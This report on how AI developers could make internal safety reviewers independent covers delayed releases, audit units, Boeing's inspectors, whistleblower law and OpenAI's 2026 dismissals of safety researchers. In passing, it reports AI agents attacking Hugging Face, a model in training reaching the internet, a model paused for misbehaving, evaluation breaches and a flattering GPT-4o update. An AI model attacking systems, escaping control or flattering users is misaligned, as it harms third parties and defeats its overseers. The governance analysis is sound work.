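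In July 2025, OpenAI delayed a more important product, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. A week before the planned release, Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) noted that this was the model's second delay that summer. OpenAI released it in early August, about three weeks late. The company had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because it could not recall the model once people had copied it.

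OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to postpone a feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content is a less clear case. Staff objected, advisers feared that the feature could become a "suicide coach", and the system for checking users' ages made too many errors. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) also reports concerns among investors and a wider change of strategy. Safety objections may have decided the matter, or they may have helped end a project that the company no longer wanted.

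### Comparing the triggers

The table leaves out that feature and the older cases at Google and Microsoft, which did not involve a general-purpose model. It includes the long-running model that OpenAI paused access to because it misbehaved in internal use.

| Case | Trigger | What came first | Who decided | Length | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | Internal review | Altman announced it | About three weeks | Missed launch date | Only after publication, by testing the model |
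| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Unexpected behaviour in staff use | Incident | Not named | Not disclosed | Loss of internal use | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, July–August 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Incident | Not named | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | "Great cost", no figure | Partly, through outside reviews |
| OpenAI's Astra restrictions, August 2026 | Possible Critical capability | Internal test | Not named | Under four weeks until release; some work longer | Delayed development and release | Partly, by testing Astra |
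| Anthropic's halt, reported August 2026 | Probably the breaches during evaluations | Incident | Not named | Several weeks for the training environments | Not disclosed | No |
| Meta's Muse delay, reported September 2026 | "Safety and security concerns" | Not disclosed | Not named | Not disclosed | Later launch | No |
| OpenAI's September stop, 2026 | Model in training reached the internet | Incident | Not named | 11 days | Competitive cost, no figure | Not before training resumed |
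| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse results on two evaluations | Internal test | Altman or his designee, under the framework | Indefinite | Lost October launch | No |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Decision to slow down | Neither | Amodei announced it | November to January | Delay of more than a month | Only indirectly, through a disclosure to investors |

Three of the nine cases, all at OpenAI, began with routine review. Four followed an incident, and the remaining two fit neither group or lack enough information to classify. Of the three routine cases, only the open-weight delay came before the Hugging Face attack. The other two came in the ten weeks after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible for the attack.

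### Stronger reviewers or more worried executives?

These cases can be read as evidence that internal review has gained authority. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests had found, before customers could complain. It has also turned some of its responses into standing requirements, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. With a standing requirement, reviewers don't have to persuade an executive to create a new check each time.

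Alternatively, review may gain authority only after public damage, and the timing supports much of this. Before the July attack, OpenAI's executives put release dates ahead of two employees' warnings about monitoring. After the attack, the company accepted a two-week pause and expensive monitoring. The danger those employees described had not changed, but the company now had much more to lose by ignoring it.

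This reading is too strong if taken literally, because the open-weight delay followed no known damage and the September pause apparently began before the public knew of the escape. A more plausible version, which fits the case of GPT-6.1 Astra well, is that a public failure makes executives more willing to listen to reviewers for a while, including about models that have had no such failure.

Executives may listen to reviewers more without giving them more power. A company that comes to believe faults are more likely should review models for longer, even if the same person still makes every decision. An outsider would see longer reviews and more cancelled launches whether or not reviewers had gained power, and could tell which had happened only when reviewers wanted to stop a model and the executive did not. No public case shows reviewers winning such a dispute.

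A stop would be a more convincing test if it came in a quiet year, when a competitor was ahead and the company had no recent model to sell instead. Of the conditions that make a stop difficult, only a close launch date applied to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Models that never get a launch date

The count of three routine stops is probably too low. If reviewers persuade a company to abandon a model early, it has no reason to announce that the model existed. The model that OpenAI deactivated became publicly known because it helped attack another company. If it had failed a test instead, OpenAI could have retired it without outsiders noticing.

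Disputes that reviewers lose can be just as hidden from the public. Suppose reviewers at one company win 23 disputes, three of which become public. At a second company, reviewers also win three public disputes, but executives overrule them in 20 others and no harm comes to light. The two companies have the same public record, even though reviewers won every dispute at the first and only 13% at the second.

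Developers could partly answer this question by publishing how often reviewers asked for a stop and how often they got one. OpenAI could get some of these figures from its Control Room, because every research job has an identifier and every stop requires an instruction. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs it has stopped this way, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

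## How can reviewers be made independent inside the company?

A reviewer who wants to stop a launch usually has to persuade someone who controls their pay, their budget or their next job. A company can weaken this conflict of interest but cannot remove it while it employs the reviewer. It can have auditors check the reviewers' work and report to the board, and change who rewards, funds and dismisses reviewers. Boeing has spent years trying to protect inspectors on its own payroll, with mixed results.

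### What internal auditors would check

A safety team asks whether a model is dangerous. Internal auditors would ask whether the safety team's methods could have revealed the danger. Schuett argues that AI developers need such auditors and suggests several things they could do:

- They could examine how the company chooses its evaluations and find out what other developers test for, which might reveal a test that nobody had run.
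- They could use early test results to predict later ones. If the predictions were poor, executives should trust the tests less.
- They could attend meetings about worrying scores and challenge convenient interpretations.
- They could hire outsiders to attack the company's security.

Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. At OpenAI, for example, they could pick ten recent updates at random and ask why the Safety Advisory Group had or had not reviewed each one. They wouldn't need to judge how dangerous the updates were.

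Schuett wants auditors to report to the board because executives may tell directors only what they want to hear. An auditor could warn OpenAI's board about a bad release, for example, without going through the chief executive.

Schuett cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a cautionary example. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned, and directors who had dismissed him resigned after criticism from staff and the public. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed this outcome, and the case shows that good information is of limited use to a board that cannot act on it.

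Schuett concedes that internal audit has three main limits. It causes friction, and its findings could delay a release. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's review of GPT-4 that would have taken weeks or months more to fix. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Finally, the quality of an audit depends on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

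Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. A missing evaluation is also harder to detect than accounting fraud, because an auditor can find fraud by comparing records but has no record of an evaluation that nobody thought of.

### Designing an audit unit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare the options for four design choices.

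| Choice | Option | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The model's abilities, tests and refusals | Examines the source of the danger directly | Needs scarce experts, can hold up releases, and goes out of date fastest |
| | Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Shows whether controls work in live use | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
| | Governance, such as who approves a release | Cheapest, with the longest-lasting findings | May approve a procedure that fails in practice |
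| Who does it | Employees | They know the company and can handle secrets safely | Outsiders may not trust them |
| | Employees with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with rare skills | Harder to coordinate |
| | An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Needs sensitive data, and may want to sell the company other services |
| How often | Yearly | Predictable and affordable | Findings may be out of date within months |
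| | Every three or six months | Catches changes sooner | Takes a lot of staff time |
| | After an incident or other surprise | Looks at the problem when it matters | Less thorough, and interrupts people who are dealing with the incident |
| | Continuously, with software | Finds some problems almost immediately | Expensive to build, and somebody has to check the software |
| What it sees | Organisation charts, policies and board minutes | Shows who is supposed to decide, at little security risk | Shows only what the company intends |
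| | Procedures and system designs | Shows whether the controls could work | A leak could help attackers get around them |
| | Interviews and incident records | Shows what staff actually do | A leak could expose weaknesses and private messages |
| | Model weights, logs and test results | Lets auditors test claims themselves | A leak could be catastrophic |

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, though they do not recommend the same arrangements for every company. The head of audit could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would have less access. A company that moves its own safety staff into audit should make them wait before they audit controls they helped to design.

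A young company could start with outside reviewers. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later used both employees and outsiders, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

They suggest auditing governance yearly, auditing more often where models or systems change quickly, and using software to check controls where this can be automated. They cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so three models would come out between yearly audits. Even a rapid audit, which takes six to eight weeks, would use up about half the time between releases. Internal audit is therefore better suited to checking how a company reviews its models than to approving each one.

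Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors inspect material in a secure room or during a short, recorded session. Gomez and colleagues say auditors who still cannot see what they need should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing. Otherwise, a board might read a favourable report as proof that the controls work, even though the auditors had seen only the rules.

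A company with little money or enthusiasm would be tempted to audit only governance. Gomez and colleagues warn against this with the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but did not fix known weaknesses before attackers used them in 2017. At OpenAI, a governance audit in early September 2026 could have confirmed that a rule for serious alerts existed. An audit of the surrounding systems could have triggered a test alert and checked whether it stopped the training run automatically, which the real alert on 20 September did not do.

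It is not clear whether any AI developer has set up a unit like this. Schuett found no public sign of one at the leading developers in 2024, though a company could have created one without announcing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, probably have internal auditors, since most listed companies do, but the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance.

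European rules may encourage more developers to make their reviewers independent. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to making someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company decides who does the assessment, so a company can sign without having independent auditors.

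### Boeing's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers certify part of their own work. Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s. Boeing has held its current form of this authority since 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a report that an expert panel completed in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews.

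More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the regulator's behalf. When they do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority and protect them from interference, but it also pays their salaries. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, manufacturers' own units routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft.

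Boeing's inspectors have more formal power than most reviewers at AI developers. They can refuse an approval that the aircraft legally needs, and the regulator can end the arrangement if Boeing abuses it. Safety staff at an AI developer usually have neither a legally required approval to withhold nor a regulator with that power over their employer.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Fortune (2024) reported that critics in Congress said afterwards that managers had put undue pressure on the employees who approved work for the FAA. In Boeing's 2019 survey of these employees, 40.1% of respondents had encountered interference or believed they had, and 37.1% were worried about retaliation if they reported it. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Aviación al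 Día (2021).

Boeing then separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and appointed a neutral ombudsperson in 2022 to advise the unit's members. The FAA gave every member a named contact at the agency and required Boeing to watch for, investigate and report undue pressure. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five.

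A second survey in May 2022 suggested that this was helping. The share of respondents who reported interference had fallen to 13.9%, and the share who feared retaliation had fallen to 24.1%. An outside firm ran this survey and worked with the FAA on the questions, so the results are not strictly comparable with those from 2019. Still, reported interference fell by about two-thirds, while fear of retaliation fell by only about one-third. Employees may stay afraid long after managers change their behaviour, particularly if they remember what happened to a colleague.

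The expert panel agreed that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom Boeing sends home first when work is short. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns.

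Other changes were mostly not put into practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced their pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms worked, Boeing did not provide any.

Interviews can give a misleading picture of how common a problem is, and the panel did not investigate particular accidents. The later record still supports its concern. SPEEA (2024), the engineers' union, alleged that two members of the unit received damaging performance reviews after they resisted heavy pressure from Boeing. According to the union's account in The Columbian, one of the engineers left and the other complained of retaliation, but Boeing closed his case because it did not meet the legal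 definition of retaliation.

The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressured a co-worker who was acting for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The co-worker had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the rules. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 for this and other violations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Many of the other violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, so the incident probably happened after most of the reforms. Senator Richard Blumenthal called such fines a cost of doing business for Boeing.

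More recent evidence is better for Boeing. The FAA took over the final certification of each 737 MAX in 2019 and each 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing the certificates. The FAA reported comparable findings from both over eight months and returned all of this certification to Boeing on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

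If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient than the government's, they should have found noticeably fewer problems in the weeks they did the inspections, so the comparison is more informative than a survey. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two, and the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. The trial also covered only the last check on a finished aircraft, while the faulty software in the crashes was part of the design. In November 2026 the US transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

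Boeing's reforms probably reduced open pressure on inspectors, but the company kept its influence over their careers. An AI developer that gives its reviewers a veto but changes nothing else would repeat Boeing's earlier arrangement, without a regulator's backing.

### Time and thresholds set in advance

A minimum review period, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lacks, mainly protects reviewers' capacity to do the work. The hurried patent examiners are the best evidence for having one, and the late findings in GPT-4's tests also support it. Neither case shows how many days of review an AI model needs, and the right number will differ between a small update and a new flagship.

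A company could get around the rule by starting the review period before the reviewers have the model. Suppose reviewers find an existing fault at a rate of 5% a day, as in the invented example of review length. In three weeks they would miss about 35% of faults. If they received the model two weeks late, they would have one week left and miss about 70%, but the company could still claim a three-week review. The period should start only when the reviewers confirm that they have the final model, its records and enough computing power to test it.

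Choosing tests and thresholds before testing protects reviewers' independence, because it leaves them less room under pressure to reinterpret a bad result or pick a favourable one. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to release, but each version of a test has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing it. If staff must choose one version in advance, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If they can run four versions and report the most favourable result, the chance rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), assuming the versions' errors are unrelated. For a similar reason, medical researchers register the main outcome they will measure before a trial starts.

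OpenAI already sets its threshold scores in advance, but no published study shows how much this improves decisions at an AI developer. The company could still make the thresholds ineffective by setting them very high, testing the model under easy conditions or changing the framework after seeing the results.

A rigid threshold also causes problems when a test reveals a danger that nobody expected, so reviewers should be free to make a threshold stricter at any time. Anyone who wants to loosen one after testing has begun should have to explain why to the board in writing.

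### Written dissent that reaches the board

Written dissent gives a reviewer more authority when it reaches people who can overrule the chief executive. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, dissents about a training run go to the managers who approve it. OpenAI could also send them to its board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic could send dissents to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

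Two OpenAI employees emailed a warning to executives before the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring such warnings to go to the board would have given directors a chance to intervene, though they might have agreed with the executives.

Boeing's experience suggests that an informal way to report safety problems is not enough. An expert panel for the FAA found that employees preferred to tell their managers about such problems. The panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved those reports systematically, and some managers might have had to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command.

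Even if a reviewer's dissent is meant to reach the board, an executive could weaken that safeguard by summarising the dissent or sending it after the launch. Colleagues could also persuade the reviewer to soften the wording for the sake of agreement. Directors should receive the original text before the release, together with the executive's reply. The company would need to send them only disagreements about whether to proceed, because directors who receive hundreds of minor complaints will soon stop reading them.

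### Pay, budget and tenure

A company can protect reviewers' independence by keeping their pay and promotion separate from launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this separation. The Boeing panel's findings on salaries are more direct evidence, although they come largely from interviews.

Managers' pay matters too, because managers set the schedule. Boeing included product safety in its bonus formula, but the panel calculated that safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 award, or about $43,000 of a $1 million bonus. With so little money tied to safety, an executive could ignore the safety target if meeting it threatened the rest of the bonus.

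Even without a launch bonus, reviewers can profit from a launch if the AI developer pays them partly in shares. A reviewer with $2 million in company shares gains $20,000 if a successful launch raises the share price by 1%. The company could pay senior reviewers in cash, or make them wait several years before selling their shares, so that faults have time to appear. Managers could still reward a cooperative reviewer with interesting projects. Some of Boeing's inspectors reported unwanted changes in their assignments after raising concerns about interference. A board committee could guard against this by comparing the pay, promotions and assignments of reviewers who objected to launches with those of reviewers who did not.

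A separate budget protects reviewers' capacity and gives them some independence from the executives whose projects they check, but there is little evidence that it helps. In the Boeing case, the panel found that the inspection unit had enough facilities, equipment and support staff, yet its members still felt pressure over their decisions.

Managers could also leave the review budget unchanged while the company released more models, which would leave less for each review. Money is of little use if product teams get priority on the computers reviewers need. The board could set a minimum amount of staff time and computing power for each major release, so that the total grew with the number of major releases.

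The most basic way to make reviewers independent is to protect them from removal. The SAG's members now serve renewable one-year terms. They could instead serve a single term of four or five years that only the board could cut short, which would give them less reason to please the chief executive, whom they advise. Internal auditors already have this kind of protection, yet Schuett still considers their independence a constant struggle, so it probably helps but does not guarantee independence.

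If the board must approve a reviewer's dismissal, the easiest way for a company to avoid that rule is to abolish the reviewer's job, which it could do during one of the reorganisations that are common at technology companies. The board should therefore also have to approve any change that removes a protected reviewer's duties, staff or access to models. But this would make a poor reviewer harder to replace, so the board would need to judge the quality of reviewers' work as well as protect them.

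### A veto in place of advice

A veto gives a reviewer authority that advice does not. If the SAG had one, a model would also stay unreleased by default until the group's members agreed.

Boeing's inspectors could refuse approval, but managers pressured some of them to sign. FAA staff told the panel that in other cases Boeing reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled the inspectors without consulting them. Reviewers who hold a veto become the target of pressure, so the veto's strength depends on how well they are protected from retaliation.

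An AI developer could advertise a veto over major releases but give it to an executive who is unlikely to use it, or define a major release so narrowly that few models need approval. If nobody uses the veto for several years, the models may have been safe, staff may have fixed problems early, or the holder may not have dared to use it. To help tell which, directors could check how often the holder threatened to use the veto and what the company changed in response.

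A reviewer with an absolute veto might be too cautious, because they would take much of the blame for a harmful release and get little credit for a useful one. A temporary veto avoids most of this problem. The head of safety could stop a release until the board had heard both sides, and the board would then have, say, five working days to decide. The chief executive could still persuade the board to approve the release, but only after the directors had read the reviewer's reasons.

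A temporary veto for the head of safety is probably the best first change for OpenAI, because its board can already reverse a decision and mainly needs to hear about it in time. The head of safety should also be protected from removal, since otherwise they might use the veto once and lose the job at the next reorganisation.

### Skill, speed and distance

Auditors lack the technical skill for some checks. An auditor trained in finance, for example, could not tell whether a biology evaluation measured the right ability. But many useful checks are simpler. An auditor could look for gaps like the one in OpenAI's Codex monitoring by comparing the number of records the agents produced with the number that reached the monitor.

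Gomez and colleagues expect that ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work on access controls, monitoring and incident response. For the rest, Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The shortage of people with both skills is therefore a reason to start with audits of systems and governance and add audits of the models later, with outside help.

Extra steps can also slow down safety fixes. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but a compulsory three-week review would have left it in place for most of a month. Companies should therefore be able to restore a version reviewers have already approved, restrict access or switch off a feature without waiting, and review the change afterwards. The exception should not cover new abilities, or a product team might describe an ordinary update as a safety fix.

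Delaying an ordinary release can also benefit the company. Schuett notes that Alphabet's shares lost 9%, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A single day's share price is weak evidence of long-term damage, but executives do notice a fall of that size.

Good evidence supports the third objection, that separate reviewers lose touch with the work. The Boeing panel found that some inspection engineers outside Washington State felt isolated and had little mentoring. Others hesitated to discuss the rules with design engineers, because a heated conversation could look like interference. This separation can make review worse, since the designers may learn about a problem only when it is expensive to fix. OpenAI's chief research officer made a similar point when he defended putting safety teams under a research executive.

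Reviewers can work closely with builders without depending on them for pay or promotion. A safety researcher could join a project at the start, suggest changes and attend its meetings, while a manager outside the project set their salary. Someone who had not helped design the safeguards would then make the final assessment. The panel recommended something similar for Boeing, where it wanted inspectors to mentor colleagues without exposing either side to undue influence. Small developers may not have enough specialists to divide the work this way and would have to bring in the final reviewer from outside.

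## Can staff report a failed review safely?

Protecting reviewers' pay and tenure does little good if nobody learns that a review went wrong. Often only a few people know that a manager cancelled a test or that an executive overruled a finding. Directors see what executives send them, and customers see only the finished model and its system card.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds that a new model gives novices much more help with a dangerous biology task than the previous model did. The score is below the company's High threshold, and the manager in charge of the system card leaves the result out. The evaluator has broken no rule but thinks the card makes the model look safer than it is.

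### Where a concern can go

An evaluator's quickest route is to tell their own manager. The finding may have been left out of the system card by mistake, and adding a paragraph takes an afternoon. But the manager may be the person who cut it. Managers may also hear the concern and proceed anyway, as OpenAI's executives did when two employees warned them about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

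Any OpenAI employee can also report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework internally, under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. The policy, published in 2024, includes an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promises to investigate, to correct the breaches it confirms and not to retaliate.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive who ran it. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about that executive to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements until 2024, when it told former employees it would not enforce them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but California law now requires both companies to keep an anonymous reporting channel.

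A hotline may not help this evaluator much. If only four people saw the biology result, the manager can guess who called. An investigator could also conclude that the card broke no rule, because OpenAI promises to publish results for each category of risk, not every result.

The board could ask to see the original result, but an employee who approaches directors takes a risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company admonished him for sending the board a memo about its weak security. He also says OpenAI told him it would not have dismissed him without the memo, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

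A regulator can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but complains that his subpoenas produced little. An employee could tell the state which test result to request.

Outside evaluators now work inside some developers and would immediately understand a failed review, but their agreements with the company limit what they can publish. Journalists can reach the most people, and newspapers exposed several of OpenAI's hurried reviews. However, a reporter may struggle to judge a biology score, and a staff evaluator would probably have to break a confidentiality agreement to share it.

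### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by the end of November 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
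|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, substantial and specific public dangers, and security gaps that could allow theft |
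| Who can receive it | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |
| Main remedy | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Depends on national law, but the employer must justify the dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

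Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biology score below the High threshold may not amount to a "specific and substantial" danger of that kind.

The evaluator has a better argument under SB 53's transparency rules. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If the missing score would change what a reader concluded about the model, the evaluator could reasonably believe that the company had broken the law. The law protects employees who have reasonable cause for that belief, even if they turn out to be wrong. If the company had acted in good faith, the state might have no case against it, but the law could still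 protect the evaluator.

If the missing finding were about flattery instead of biology, SB 53 would probably not protect the evaluator. California's general whistleblower law might, since it protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law, including laws against misleading customers. But the evaluator would need a lawyer to work out which law applied, and many people would give up at that point.

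SB 53 also requires large developers to pass anonymous reports to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report made the week before a launch could therefore reach the board two months after the launch.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and document their work for regulators, but it does not require a system card. A European evaluator who reports that their company left a failed result out of its system card would therefore have a stronger case if the company had also left it out of the documents it sent to regulators. The EU's whistleblower directive lets people go public if internal and official reports bring no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably fear an imminent danger to the public. EU countries apply these protections through their own laws, so the protections may do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

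Grassley's bill would protect contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and would cover reports of dangers that don't involve breaking a law. But the evaluator would still have to show a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law. All three schemes suit an employee who has discovered an imminent disaster better than one who thinks a published report is too reassuring.

### The dismissals of October 2026

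On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people who "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had recently voiced alarm about AI publicly. On 11 September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

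Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

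Wang's case is different. OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that IT failed to remove it when she asked. They say she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. TechCrunch asked which policies the three fired researchers had broken and got no direct answer, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

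The fullest account came later in October in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI had been investigating a leak about its models' design after The Information reported on 1 September that a new technique in Astra revealed less of the model's reasoning. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack.

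All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on model design with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

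OpenAI's explanation is broadly plausible. A company investigating a leak has good reason to worry when staff discuss sensitive work in disappearing messages. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also erase the record that could have shown whether he and Balesni followed the rules.

The lack of detail counts against OpenAI, because it could have given the three researchers a written explanation without publishing any secrets, and they say it never did. But OpenAI may not have set out to silence them. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni says part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

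The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. It does show that OpenAI investigated a leak, that two of the three had jobs involving close contact with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI objected to at least one way they communicated. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, on 16 November.

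SB 53 might help the three with only part of their case. The law does not list METR as a recipient, so conversations with it would not normally be protected. Warnings to their own managers could be protected if they concerned a specific and substantial danger. If the three sued and showed that such warnings had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Its public statements would not be enough to prove this.

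### The effect on those who stayed

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but not knowing why OpenAI dismissed the three could itself make employees more cautious, since the safest course is to avoid anything that might have been the reason.

Even moderate fear can keep failed reviews from being reported when few people know about them. Suppose two people know about each failed review, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has an 80% chance of reporting it, 4% of failed reviews go unreported. If fear lowers that chance to 50%, the share rises to 25%.

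OpenAI told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping an open culture. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere. He thinks it can win back trust only through actions that require it to give something up, and that clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test.

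### Secrets and safety concerns

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A competitor could copy a model's design, and an attacker could use a description of a weak safeguard. Leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and colleagues write that the article in The Information undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limit models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

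Reviewers can report many failures without revealing such secrets. The evaluator in the example would need to disclose only the name of the test, the score and what the system card left out. The dispute over Astra is harder because the design itself was the safety concern. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR but excludes model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new architecture was unsafe would have to take the concern elsewhere.

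Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a broader arrangement, in which developers would set up an anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If no such process existed, staff should be free to go public, while still protecting trade secrets as far as possible. The evaluator in the example could then report a misleading card without first proving that it was illegal. The company would have to trust the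 independent organisation with its secrets without controlling it.

The three dismissed employees made the simpler request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules could name the approved channels, list the information that staff may never share, and require a quick answer when someone is unsure. A channel that kept records would let the company check what an employee had disclosed and let the employee prove it. Some staff would not use a recorded channel to complain about the executives who control it, so they would also need an anonymous route to the board.

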